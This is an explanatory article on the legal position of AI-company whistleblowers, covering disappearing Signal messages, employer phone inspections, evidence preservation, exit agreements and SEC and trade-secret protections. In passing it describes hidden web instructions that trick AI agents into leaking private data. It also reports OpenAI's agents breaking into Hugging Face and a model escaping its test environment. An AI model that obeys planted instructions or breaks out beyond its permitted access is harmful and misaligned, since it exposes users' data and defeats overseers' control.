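Lawyer-client privilege lets people keep confidential conversations with their lawyers out of court. The privilege depends on confidentiality, so whistleblowers can lose it by writing to a lawyer on a system their employer monitors.

In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development Company* (2011), a California appeal court ruled that an employee's emails to a lawyer were not privileged. Gina Holmes, an executive's assistant, had used her work email account to write to the lawyer about a possible claim against her employer. The company banned personal use of the account, warned that it might inspect messages at any time, and told employees they had no right to privacy in them. The court compared sending the emails to talking loudly with a lawyer in the employer's conference room with the door open.

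The New Jersey Supreme Court reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency*. Marina Stengart had also used a company laptop, but she wrote to her lawyer through a password-protected personal Yahoo account. The browser saved copies on the laptop, and an expert working for the company recovered them after she left. The court held that she could reasonably expect those emails to stay private, partly because the company's policy did not clearly cover personal accounts. It added that even a clear policy would not entitle an employer to read such messages.

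The outcome therefore depends on the account, the employer's policy and the state. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where *Holmes* is the more relevant precedent. A court there might still treat a personal account more generously than a work one. Bosworth's warning about Gmail could make it harder for Meta's staff to claim that they expected privacy on a work computer.

A personal phone with a personal account avoids most of this trouble. The risk to privilege explains why someone would use their own device, but not why they would set messages to disappear. Clients often want to keep their lawyer's advice, and Greenblatt was not the researchers' lawyer.

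### Protecting the other person and limiting a theft

Disappearing messages limit what one person's phone can reveal about someone else. This could protect a journalist's source or a colleague who complained about a manager in a private message. When OpenAI's investigators asked to see chats with Greenblatt, any messages left on the phones would also have exposed his side of the conversation. None of the three researchers has given this as a reason, so in their case it is only an inference.

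Signal's developers have described disappearing messages as protection for when someone loses control of a device. *Disappearing messages for Signal* (moxie0, 2016) called the feature "minimalist data hygiene". *Embrace ephemerality with default disappearing messages* (jimio, 2021) said it limits how much history is left on a phone if its owner is "physically separated from it". Encryption protects messages in transit, but a thief who can unlock the phone can read any messages still stored there.

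AI agents have made this kind of loss more likely. An agent may need access to many apps to do errands for its user, and websites can contain hidden instructions that trick it into sending private data to an attacker. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, told Fortune (2025) that an agent with access to someone's Signal messages "really nullifies our reason for being". Setting messages to disappear can't stop such an attack, but it reduces the number of messages an attacker can steal.

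Employees of frontier developers have more reason than most to worry, because they know secrets that rival companies and foreign governments want. Korbak defended the setting as good security practice, which fits this explanation. After the Journal's story appeared, he complained in a post on X that, to OpenAI, "disappearing messages were too much security". But he gave this defence after the company had fired him, when he had an interest in making the setting sound routine.

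### Ordinary habit

Some people turn on a disappearing-message timer once and forget about it. Since 2021, Signal has let users set a default timer for every new chat they start, so a timer in one chat may come from a default the user chose years earlier. Or the other person in the chat may have set it. Hindustan Times does not report whether the researchers used timers in chats with people other than Greenblatt.

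Habit is a weaker excuse when the conversation is official business. When US officials discussed military action over Signal, 404 Media praised the app's security but argued that the officials should have used government channels, partly because the law required them to keep records. For a private company's staff, the duty to preserve messages depends instead on whether they expect a lawsuit or an investigation. But METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was official work for Korbak, so OpenAI could reasonably want a record of what he told the investigators, even if he told them nothing secret.

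### The Aschenbrenner case

OpenAI's best-known earlier leak case was about a document, and neither side's public account depends on disappearing messages. The case began when a hacker breached OpenAI and stole information. The company told its employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. According to Fortune (2024), the breach led Leopold Aschenbrenner to send the board a memo warning that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

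OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. At about the same time, it fired Pavel Izmailov, his colleague on Superalignment, the team working on how to control future AI systems. The Information reported that the company accused both of leaking. According to Fortune's summary of that report, Aschenbrenner allegedly leaked to journalists, but he says he only asked outside researchers to comment on a harmless document.

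The two sides also disagree about the memo. OpenAI told the New York Times that the memo had nothing to do with the dismissal. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that the company had explicitly said the memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him. Without the document and OpenAI's record of the decision, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company might sincerely object to a leak and still punish it more harshly because the employee had already annoyed its leaders.

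The case may have made other employees more careful about sharing documents with outside researchers, even documents they consider harmless, and some may have moved those conversations to Signal as a result. This is speculation, but if it is right, a strict response to one suspected leak made later ones harder to investigate.

### What using Signal proves

Leakers also have reason to use these tools. A leaker who knows that the company can search Slack will avoid it, and one who expects an investigation will want the messages deleted. OpenAI therefore had reason to notice the disappearing-message timers, but how much weight it should have given them depends on how many innocent employees also use them.

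Consider an invented example. A company investigates 100 employees who have all used Signal to write to the same outside researcher, and 10 of them have leaked secrets to him. Suppose that 80% of the leakers use disappearing messages, and that 60% of the other employees do too because the setting is popular. The investigators will find timers on the phones of 8 leakers and 54 innocent people. The probability that an employee with a timer is a leaker is

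8 ÷ (8 + 54) ≈ 13%.

Before looking at the phone, the investigators should have put the chance that its owner was a leaker at 10%, so finding a disappearing-message timer should barely change their estimate. An employee without a timer is somewhat less likely to be a leaker, at 2 in 38, or about 5%.

Now suppose that only 10% of innocent employees use timers. The investigators will find them on the phones of 8 leakers and 9 innocent people, so the probability that an employee with a timer is a leaker rises to 8 in 17, or about 47%. That would justify further investigation, but the employee would still be slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

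The starting probability that an employee is a leaker also matters. If only 1% of employees were leakers, finding that someone used a disappearing-message timer would raise the probability that they were one to just 7%, even if innocent people rarely used timers. Anybody with access to OpenAI's code could reportedly see many projects, which suggests that many people could have leaked and that the starting probability for any one of them was low, unless the investigators had other evidence.

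Korbak claims that disappearing messages are standard practice in Silicon Valley, which implies that a large share of the people who use them are innocent. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a count. If he is right, OpenAI's investigators could learn very little from the timers.

A disappearing-message timer would mean little if someone had used it in every chat for years, but it would look much worse if they had turned it on only for Greenblatt, shortly before the Astra story appeared. OpenAI's investigators may know which is the case, but the company has not said.

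A Signal chat about work is much better evidence for OpenAI's simpler complaint, that staff used an unapproved app, than it is for leaking. An employee can use an unapproved app without leaking anything.

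## May an employer inspect a personal phone, and may an employee delete messages?

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, an employer investigating misconduct may ask an employee to hand over relevant private messages. It is less clear whether the employer may make the employee open the app in front of an investigator. Employees may usually delete their own messages until a lawsuit or an official investigation becomes likely. This is a general explanation, not legal advice, and small differences in the facts can change the answer.

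### Why employers investigate leaks

A company that ignored a leak about a model's design could lose trade-secret protection for the design, which would make it harder to sue a competitor for using it. Investigators have a good-faith reason to want to see private chats, because the company's logs record who opened a file but not what that person later described to a friend from memory.

Spying is a real danger too. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to an Associated Press story in The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested an engineer on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison (Engadget, *OpenAI says it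 found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices*, 2026). His lawyer says he will fight the charges (Entrepreneur, *A Former OpenAI Employee Was Arrested for Bugging a Company Conference Room*). OpenAI says it has no sign that he took model weights, source code or customer data. Nobody has said publicly whether he was working for anyone else.

The bugging can't have prompted the examination of the three researchers' phones. Prosecutors think the engineer installed the recorder on about 28 September, several days after OpenAI's investigators looked at the phones. In the public account of the case, the evidence against him comes from office cameras, his searches on a company productivity tool, a bag he left behind and a chatbot account linked to his wife, not from asking colleagues to unlock their phones.

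### Section 980 of California's Labor Code

California has restricted employers' access to private accounts since 2013. Section 980 (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*) defines "social media" as almost any electronic account or content, including email and "instant and text messages", so it covers Signal chats.

An employer must not require or request an employee to:

- disclose a username or password for getting into personal social media;
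- access personal social media in the employer's presence;
- divulge any personal social media, unless the investigation exception applies.

Under the exception, an employer keeps its "existing rights and obligations" to ask an employee to disclose personal social media during an investigation. The employer must reasonably believe the material is relevant to alleged misconduct or lawbreaking, and may use it only for that investigation or a related proceeding. A separate clause lets employers demand the password to a device they issued.

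A search for a leaker is an investigation of misconduct, so OpenAI could probably have asked the researchers for copies of their chats with Greenblatt, the suspected recipient. It would have had a much weaker case for reading their other chats. Winston & Strawn's *California Social Media Law Likely Does Not Protect Background Checks* (2013) also describes the exception as narrow, covering workplace investigations but not general enquiries about a job applicant.

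It is less clear whether an employer can ask someone to unlock a phone and open Signal during a meeting. That looks like accessing social media in the employer's presence, which is banned, and only the separate ban on making employees "divulge" social media mentions the exception. An employer could argue that the exception covers all three bans because it begins with "Nothing in this section", and that showing someone a chat counts as divulging it. CalChamber's *Restricted Access to Personal Social Media Account* goes further, telling employers that they can require an employee to "access, log in, or divulge" during an investigation.

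The employee's reading of the text seems better. The exception covers requests rather than orders, and it preserves only the rights an employer already had. But a judge might find it odd to let a company ask for screenshots of a chat but not look at the same chat on the phone. No appeal court appears to have settled the point.

The section also leaves "personal" undefined. OpenAI could argue that Korbak's messages to METR's contractor were company business, even though he sent them from his own phone. If an employer searches for a leaker but dismisses someone for their Signal settings, it has arguably used the chats for a different purpose. The company would probably answer that the settings were part of the same misconduct.

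Employees who think an employer broke section 980 will probably have to sue. The original act, in LegiScan's *CA AB1844* (2012), does not require the state's Labor Commissioner to investigate violations. Gordon Rees' *California Labor Code Will Limit an Employer's Right to Ask for Access* notes that legislators set no specific penalty, but says employees could probably sue for one under the state's existing Private Attorneys General Act.

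### Consent when refusal can cost the job

Police with a warrant can seize a phone, but a company's security officers need the owner's agreement, and the owner may fear dismissal for refusing. Section 980 forbids employers from punishing someone for refusing an unlawful request, but not for refusing a lawful one. An employee called into a meeting has to guess whether the exception makes the request lawful, and can lose their job if they guess wrong.

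*Pietrylo v. Hillstone Restaurant Group*, a 2009 New Jersey case, is one of the few to test this kind of consent. Restaurant staff had complained about their managers in a private MySpace group. A hostess gave a manager her password, and later testified that she thought she would get into trouble if she refused. The jury found that the managers had accessed the group without valid authorisation, and the judge upheld the verdict.

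The case would offer limited help to someone whose employer read their Signal chats. The jury applied the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that covers messages held by a communications service, but Signal keeps messages on its users' devices. In *Garcia v. City of Laredo* (2012), a federal appeals court ruled that the act does not cover texts and photos stored on a phone.

California employees can also rely on the state constitution, which protects privacy against private companies as well as the government. Since *Hill v. NCAA* (1994), California courts have considered how private the information was, how serious the intrusion was and how good a reason the other side had. They would probably look far more favorably on a request to see one chat after a serious leak than on a search through photos and family messages. Employees can ask for a written request and time to call a lawyer,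 but at-will employers can usually refuse both.

### California's new workplace-monitoring laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed several workplace AI bills on 30 September 2026, about a week after OpenAI examined the phones. Dickinson Wright's *The Boss Is Watching. Now The Law Is Watching The Boss* (2026) counts four, including SB 951, which covers layoffs caused by automation. None of them would have stopped the examinations, even if they had been in force.

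California's AB 1331 bans employers from monitoring staff in workplace bathrooms from 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Governor Signs Array of Employment Bills, Vetoes Menopause Protected Category Bill* (2026). Earlier versions, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026), would also have covered other staff areas and let employees leave tracking tools behind when off duty.

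From the same date, AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would also have barred them from using surveillance to infer who was engaging in legally protected activity. Legislators removed that provision, which could have helped whistleblowers.

Both laws define a surveillance tool as something that collects information "by means other than direct observation by a person". A security officer who reads an employee's phone is observing directly, so even a broader ban on such tools might not have covered what OpenAI did.

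SB 947 is more relevant to leak investigations, but it doesn't take effect until 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a human corroborate the result and must tell the employee in writing that it used the system. Employers also may not use one to predict and punish employees' use of their legal rights.

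OpenAI reportedly has a version of ChatGPT that lists who had access to leaked information. If a company relied mainly on a program like that to dismiss someone, SB 947 could require the company to find supporting evidence. But the civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

Since 1 January 2026, California's privacy regulations have required larger businesses to assess the privacy risks before they start systematically monitoring staff to infer things such as work performance, according to the employment law firm Littler. For monitoring that began earlier, the assessment is due by 31 December 2027, according to JD Supra's *California's 2026 CCPA Regulations*. The regulations don't require businesses to get employees' permission for the monitoring.

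### When deletion becomes unlawful

No general US law requires private-sector employees to keep their personal messages, but some industries have special rules. US regulators have fined Wall Street firms more than $2 billion because staff discussed business on apps such as WhatsApp and the firms kept no records of those conversations. AI companies do not seem to face a comparable rule about staff messages.

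The duty to preserve evidence begins when someone reasonably expects a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone files one. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeals court held that the duty begins only once a lawsuit is probable, not merely possible. The duty applies to both sides, but it can start earlier for employees because they may decide to sue long before the employer suspects it.

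Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence in federal lawsuits. The judge first decides whether a party should have kept the information, whether the party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and whether it can be replaced from another source. Disappearing messages are often hard to replace because the other person in the chat has no copy either.

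If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order only what is needed to repair that harm, which might include letting the other side tell the jury about the deletion. The judge can impose harsher sanctions only after finding that the party that lost the messages intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge may then presume that the messages were unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or end the case in the other side's favour.

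A company can lose a lawsuit for deleting messages, as AllRide did in *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2020). WeRide, a self-driving car company, had accused former employees and AllRide, a rival, of stealing its trade secrets. After WeRide sued, AllRide continued to automatically delete emails once they were 90 days old. After the court issued an injunction, AllRide's staff began using disappearing messages on the app DingTalk. The judge found that AllRide had meant to destroy evidence and imposed terminating sanctions, which meant that it lost without a trial on whether it had stolen anything.

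Google received a milder sanction in an antitrust case brought by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on. After Epic sued in 2020, Google let each employee decide which chats to save. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep evidence from its opponents. He told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic.

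Individual employees face the same rule. In *Fast v. GoDaddy* (2022), a former employee suing for discrimination had deleted Facebook posts and withdrawn more than 100 messages to a colleague. The judge decided to tell the jury that it could hold the missing evidence against her. A whistleblower who lets relevant messages disappear after deciding to sue could face the same penalty.

Deletion can also be a crime. Under a federal statute, destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation hasn't begun. The prosecutor would have to prove that intent, which would be difficult if the person had used the same disappearing-message timer in every chat for years.

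### Company policy and the law

An employee can break company policy without breaking any law, for example by using Signal for work when the company has approved only Slack. The employer can usually dismiss an at-will employee for this, but it has no grounds to call the police. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI accused the three researchers of violating its policies, not of breaking a law.

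OpenAI might still have had a legal reason to object to the timers, although it has not publicly given one. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it could expect lawsuits or government investigations, and California's attorney general did sue in November. OpenAI therefore probably had to keep its records of the attack, which could have included Korbak's messages about it to METR's contractor.

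It is uncertain whether that duty covered messages on his own phone, because a company normally has to produce only what it controls. Dickinson Wright reports that in May 2026 a judge in a case about hiring software ruled that the software company Workday did not control its customers' data, because its contracts gave it no right to demand it. OpenAI could make a similar argument, because Section 980 limits its right to demand private messages. OpenAI could have avoided much of this uncertainty by telling staff to keep all discussion of the attack on Slack, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

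### What deletion costs the whistleblower

An employee who claims retaliation has to show what they reported, who knew about it and when. If the report was a Signal message that has since disappeared, the manager can deny receiving it or remember it as a casual remark. The employer usually still has its own emails and Slack messages, but the employee loses access to them the day they are dismissed.

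Timers also let the employer argue that it would have dismissed anyone who conducted company business in disappearing messages. The employee might disprove this by showing that managers did the same, but the messages that would prove it may have disappeared too.

Using separate channels is therefore safer. A whistleblower can discuss their fears on Signal and make the formal report by email or through the company's reporting system, which creates a dated record. A private note of the date, the recipient and their reply is also useful, as long as it contains no company secrets.

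### Copying documents as evidence

Employees who don't trust the company to keep the evidence may be tempted to copy it. Copying is risky because most confidentiality agreements forbid it and courts only sometimes protect employees who do it.

In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), Kathy Niswander had joined a lawsuit accusing her employer of paying women less. She gave her lawyers confidential customer files, which had nothing to do with pay, to help her remember incidents of what she saw as retaliation. The company fired her, and a federal appeal court sided with the company. The court listed six things to consider:

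- how the employee obtained the documents;
- who received them;
- how confidential they were and how relevant to the claim;
- why the employee handed them over, including whether a court process required it;
- what the employer's privacy policy covered;
- whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

Niswander had obtained the files innocently and shown them only to her lawyers. But the files were barely relevant, and she could have described the incidents without them.

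Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at the online bank BofI, had more success in court. He copied files, reported suspected wrongdoing to federal regulators, and emailed some material to his mother for safekeeping. He sued the bank for retaliation, and it sued him for taking its information. In 2017 a federal judge in California declined to throw out his defence that public policy protected whistleblowers who took documents. The judge thought his conduct might be reasonable if the files related to what he was reporting, but left the disputed facts for trial. In 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million.

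Copying can reduce what an employee wins even if the employer discovers it much later. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a secretary who feared losing her job because of her age had copied confidential financial papers to protect herself. The US Supreme Court let her discrimination claim go ahead. But it held that if the employer would have fired her for the copying alone, an employee in her position generally cannot get the job back and can claim lost pay only up to the day the employer discovered the copying.

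An AI researcher who copies a failed safety test and gives it only to a lawyer is in a much stronger position than one who copies a folder of model designs, because the designs are more valuable to competitors and probably prove less about the danger. It is often safest to write down a document's title, date and location so that a lawyer can demand it later.

### A worked timeline

Suppose Maya, a safety researcher at a California AI company, sets her Signal messages to disappear after one week, and no earlier lawsuit or legal order affects them.

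| Date | What happens | What Maya may delete |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | She discusses a worrying safety test with an outside researcher | Any of her own messages, as far as the law is concerned. Company policy may be stricter |
| 1 April | She reports the test to her manager by email | The same, unless she already expects a lawsuit |
| 20 April | The company announces a leak investigation and tells staff to keep messages to outsiders | Only messages unrelated to the test, her report or the suspected leak |
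| 4 May | The company dismisses her | Only messages unrelated to the dispute, which now includes her dismissal |
| 1 July | She sues for retaliation | The same, and the court can now sanction her for relevant messages she has lost |

The announcement on 20 April is the hardest point to judge, because a court might later decide that an internal investigation did not yet make a lawsuit probable. But Maya would take a serious risk by deleting anything relevant, and the company could dismiss her for ignoring its instruction.

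She also has to deal with the disappearing-message timer. Her messages of 2 March disappeared long before the dispute. If she wrote to the researcher again on 18 April, those messages will disappear about five days after the announcement unless she takes screenshots, because turning the timer off saves only later messages. The screenshots should stay on her phone or go to her lawyer, since posting them or sending them to friends could be a new breach of confidentiality.

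OpenAI also told staff about its leak investigation before it examined the three researchers' phones. The researchers could fairly easily defend the loss of any messages that disappeared before that announcement, unless they already had a duty to keep records of the Hugging Face attack. They would find it harder to explain later losses, especially if OpenAI had told them to keep everything. The company has not published any such instruction or said when the messages disappeared.

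## What can confidentiality and exit agreements forbid?

Employees of AI companies usually sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and some sign a second agreement when they leave. The exit agreement can add a non-disparagement clause, as OpenAI's did until May 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. The agreement banned former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, according to a Vox passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. The practice seems to date back to 2017, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers.

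A departing employee received a letter giving them 60 days to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) if they wanted to keep their vested units. The release contained the ban on criticism. People who signed could not tell colleagues what was in it, so the next person to leave had no warning.

In return, OpenAI offered only equity that the employee already held. A contract normally requires each side to give something, so a court might have refused to enforce this one. But few people would risk most of their savings to find out. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", as Business Insider reported.

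### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mostly working on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the equity he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. If both figures are right, his family would have had roughly $300,000 to $350,000 left.

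Kokotajlo risked the money to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI, although he said he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He also pointed out that the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so he still couldn't publish confidential information about the company.

AIWI reports that OpenAI contacted him within three hours of the Vox story. The company soon said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units and never would, so he appears to have lost nothing.

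### OpenAI's reversal

The day after the story, Sam Altman wrote that he had not known about the threat to equity. In the post, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces, he called it "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai". Vox then published incorporation documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. His signature shows that he approved those powers, though he may not have read the documents closely.

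Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew. He made the accusation in a court declaration supporting a brief by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). Markov now works for Anthropic, a competitor, and the published documents do not show whether his accusation is true.

On 23 May OpenAI sent former employees a memo confirming that they would keep their vested units. The company also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee.

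It is unclear how many people this freed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described them as a majority of past employees. But Press Herald (2024) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said in August that the company had voided the clauses for "all current and former employees". The company may have dropped the mutual clauses by then, or the spokesperson may have simplified.

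AIWI counts only five people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, and cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed. Many of the others may have seen no reason to announce their release, but outsiders largely have to rely on OpenAI's own statement that it released them.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the agreements. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes their letter to Gary Gensler, who then chaired the agency. The whistleblowers alleged that:

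- the ban on criticism made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret;
- staff had to give up the rewards that the law offers to whistleblowers.

OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to report to any government agency. The whistleblowers' lawyers wanted the SEC to act even though OpenAI was changing its contracts. They pointed out that in 2015 the SEC had sanctioned KBR, an engineering company, although KBR had agreed to fix its wording.

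No SEC action against OpenAI over the complaint has become public. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements that July, and Senator Grassley (2024), a Republican, sent his own letter on 1 August. He asked about any SEC investigation and how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities.

The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have dropped the complaint or may still be working on it. It generally has five years from a violation to seek a penalty, so it has until about May 2029 to seek one over the last of the old agreements. It is probably already too late to do so for the earliest ones.

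### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The other named signatories were Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

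The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles. By late 2026 no company appears to have adopted all of them, though some have acted on parts:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested equity. OpenAI has removed the ban from its standard exit papers. Anthropic began removing similar terms on 1 June 2024, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said it would not enforce the old ones.
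2. Companies would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since April 2024, but an internal hotline meets only part of this request.
3. Companies would let staff raise concerns with the public, regulators and independent experts, as long as they protected trade secrets. The open dialogue with outside safety researchers that OpenAI endorsed after the October 2026 firings, as KJZZ reported, is narrower than a right to address the public, and OpenAI has not published it as a binding commitment.
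4. Companies would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. No company appears to have agreed to this.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that executives are right to worry that staff could release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. As a safeguard, the letter concedes that staff should first use an anonymous process, if an adequate one exists. But it does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate. A company would probably think its hotline qualified, but an employee who distrusted the hotline would disagree, and the secret would be out before anyone resolved the dispute.

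The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, checks whether each company has said publicly that its secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety whistleblowing. AIWI reports that in the January 2026 edition of the institute's index, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero. A zero means that a company has disclosed no such protection, though its contracts may still include one.

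After Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of public policy, published a book critical of the company, Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting the book. Arbitration is a private process that replaces a court. Transformer describes her appearing on stage in London in 2025 and sealing her lips whenever the conversation came close to Facebook.

Some readers found the Right to Warn letter disappointingly vague. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times story. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The signatories said confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more. This is plausible, since OpenAI had dropped only the ban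 on criticism, but the letter would also have been vague if they had nothing specific to report.

### Reporting to the SEC under Rule 21F-17

SEC Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such communication counts as impeding it. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because it had required departing staff to give up whistleblower rewards in their exit agreements.

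The SEC still enforces the rule. In May 2026 it settled a similar case against the shoe retailer Foot Locker, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). Foot Locker's agreements let former staff take part in SEC investigations but denied them any reward. The OpenAI whistleblowers had made the same complaint about rewards, and the case suggests it was sound.

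The rule's main weakness for AI employees is that it covers only reports to the SEC about securities law. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model could break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face, as happened in July 2026, and warned a government body. The rule would help if the company had misled investors about how secure its tests were and the employee told the SEC. This could happen at a private company too, since private companies also raise money from investors. But if the company had not misled investors, the employee would have only a safety concern, and the rule would not override the confidentiality agreement.

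The rule also does not protect an employee who takes the warning to METR or a newspaper. Employees generally cannot sue under it themselves, so they depend on the SEC to enforce it.

### Trade-secret immunity

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official. Those who meet its conditions are immune from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law. They may also include the secret in a court filing if they file it under seal.

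Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or in a policy those agreements refer to. An employer that fails to do so can still sue an employee for taking a trade secret, but cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee.

The employee must make the disclosure solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, though the suspicion can turn out to be wrong. If the employee in the Hugging Face example described the weak test environment to a lawyer and asked whether it broke any law, the immunity would probably cover that conversation. It would probably not cover someone who told an official about the tests while believing they were dangerous but lawful. Nor would it cover giving the same description to METR, even in confidence, because METR is neither a government agency nor the employee's lawyer.

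The immunity may not prevent a lawsuit either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He said he was investigating unlawful conduct. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because the employee still had to prove facts supporting his defence. The statute also refers only to liability under trade secret law, so an employer might still sue for breach of contract. A court could well reject that claim on public policy grounds, but the employee would have to pay a lawyer to contest it.

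### California's limits on silencing employees

California law is stricter about exit agreements. Since 2022, section 12964.5 of its Government Code has barred employers from using them to stop people disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. An exit agreement that forbids criticism must include a sentence preserving the right to disclose such acts. The employer must also tell the departing employee that they may consult a lawyer, and give them at least five business days to do so.

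Section 232.5 of the Labor Code also stops employers from forbidding staff to discuss their working conditions, but it does not let staff reveal trade secrets. An AI researcher could probably say that impossible deadlines were exhausting the testing team, but could not rely on this section to publish the test results.

Neither section clearly protects a former employee who criticizes a company for reckless but lawful conduct. A California employer could therefore still ask departing staff to agree not to make such criticisms, as long as the agreement included the required exception for unlawful acts. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily stopped asking for this. According to a Lawfare article quoted by AIWI, OpenAI's promises "did not change the underlying legal reality" that had allowed it to propose the agreements.

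SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, partly fills the gap by barring contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk to officials or managers. It does not cover reports of smaller dangers that break no law, or warnings to the public.

### Pressure from equity without a written gag

A company can discourage criticism without mentioning it in any contract. Suppose an employee, Priya, holds $3 million of vested shares in a private AI company and expects another $1 million to vest over the next two years. If the company dismisses her, she normally loses the unvested $1 million. She keeps the vested shares, but she can't sell them on a stock exchange and may need the company's permission to sell them privately.

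Many private companies deal with this by occasionally arranging for investors to buy shares from staff. The company typically decides when to hold a sale, who can take part and how much each person can sell. Its contracts may also let it buy back a former employee's shares, sometimes at a price it has a large say in setting. Priya may therefore stay quiet even if nobody has threatened her. If she speaks out and the company leaves her out of the next sale, she will struggle to prove retaliation, because the company can say investors wanted only a limited number of shares.

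OpenAI's promise never to cancel vested units does not remove this kind of pressure. The company doesn't appear to have published its current rules on who may join a share sale or when it may buy shares back. Transformer also points out that most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose large future payouts if the company fired them.

A stock market listing weakens the company's control, because staff can eventually sell their shares to anyone. Google and Meta have been listed for years, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) says in *AI* that OpenAI may follow in 2027.

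Anthropic (2026) filed for its own listing on 26 October and set its share price at $83 on 18 November. Its employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Most staff must sell the rest through a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They must wait at least 30 days after making the plan before they sell, and many must wait 60.

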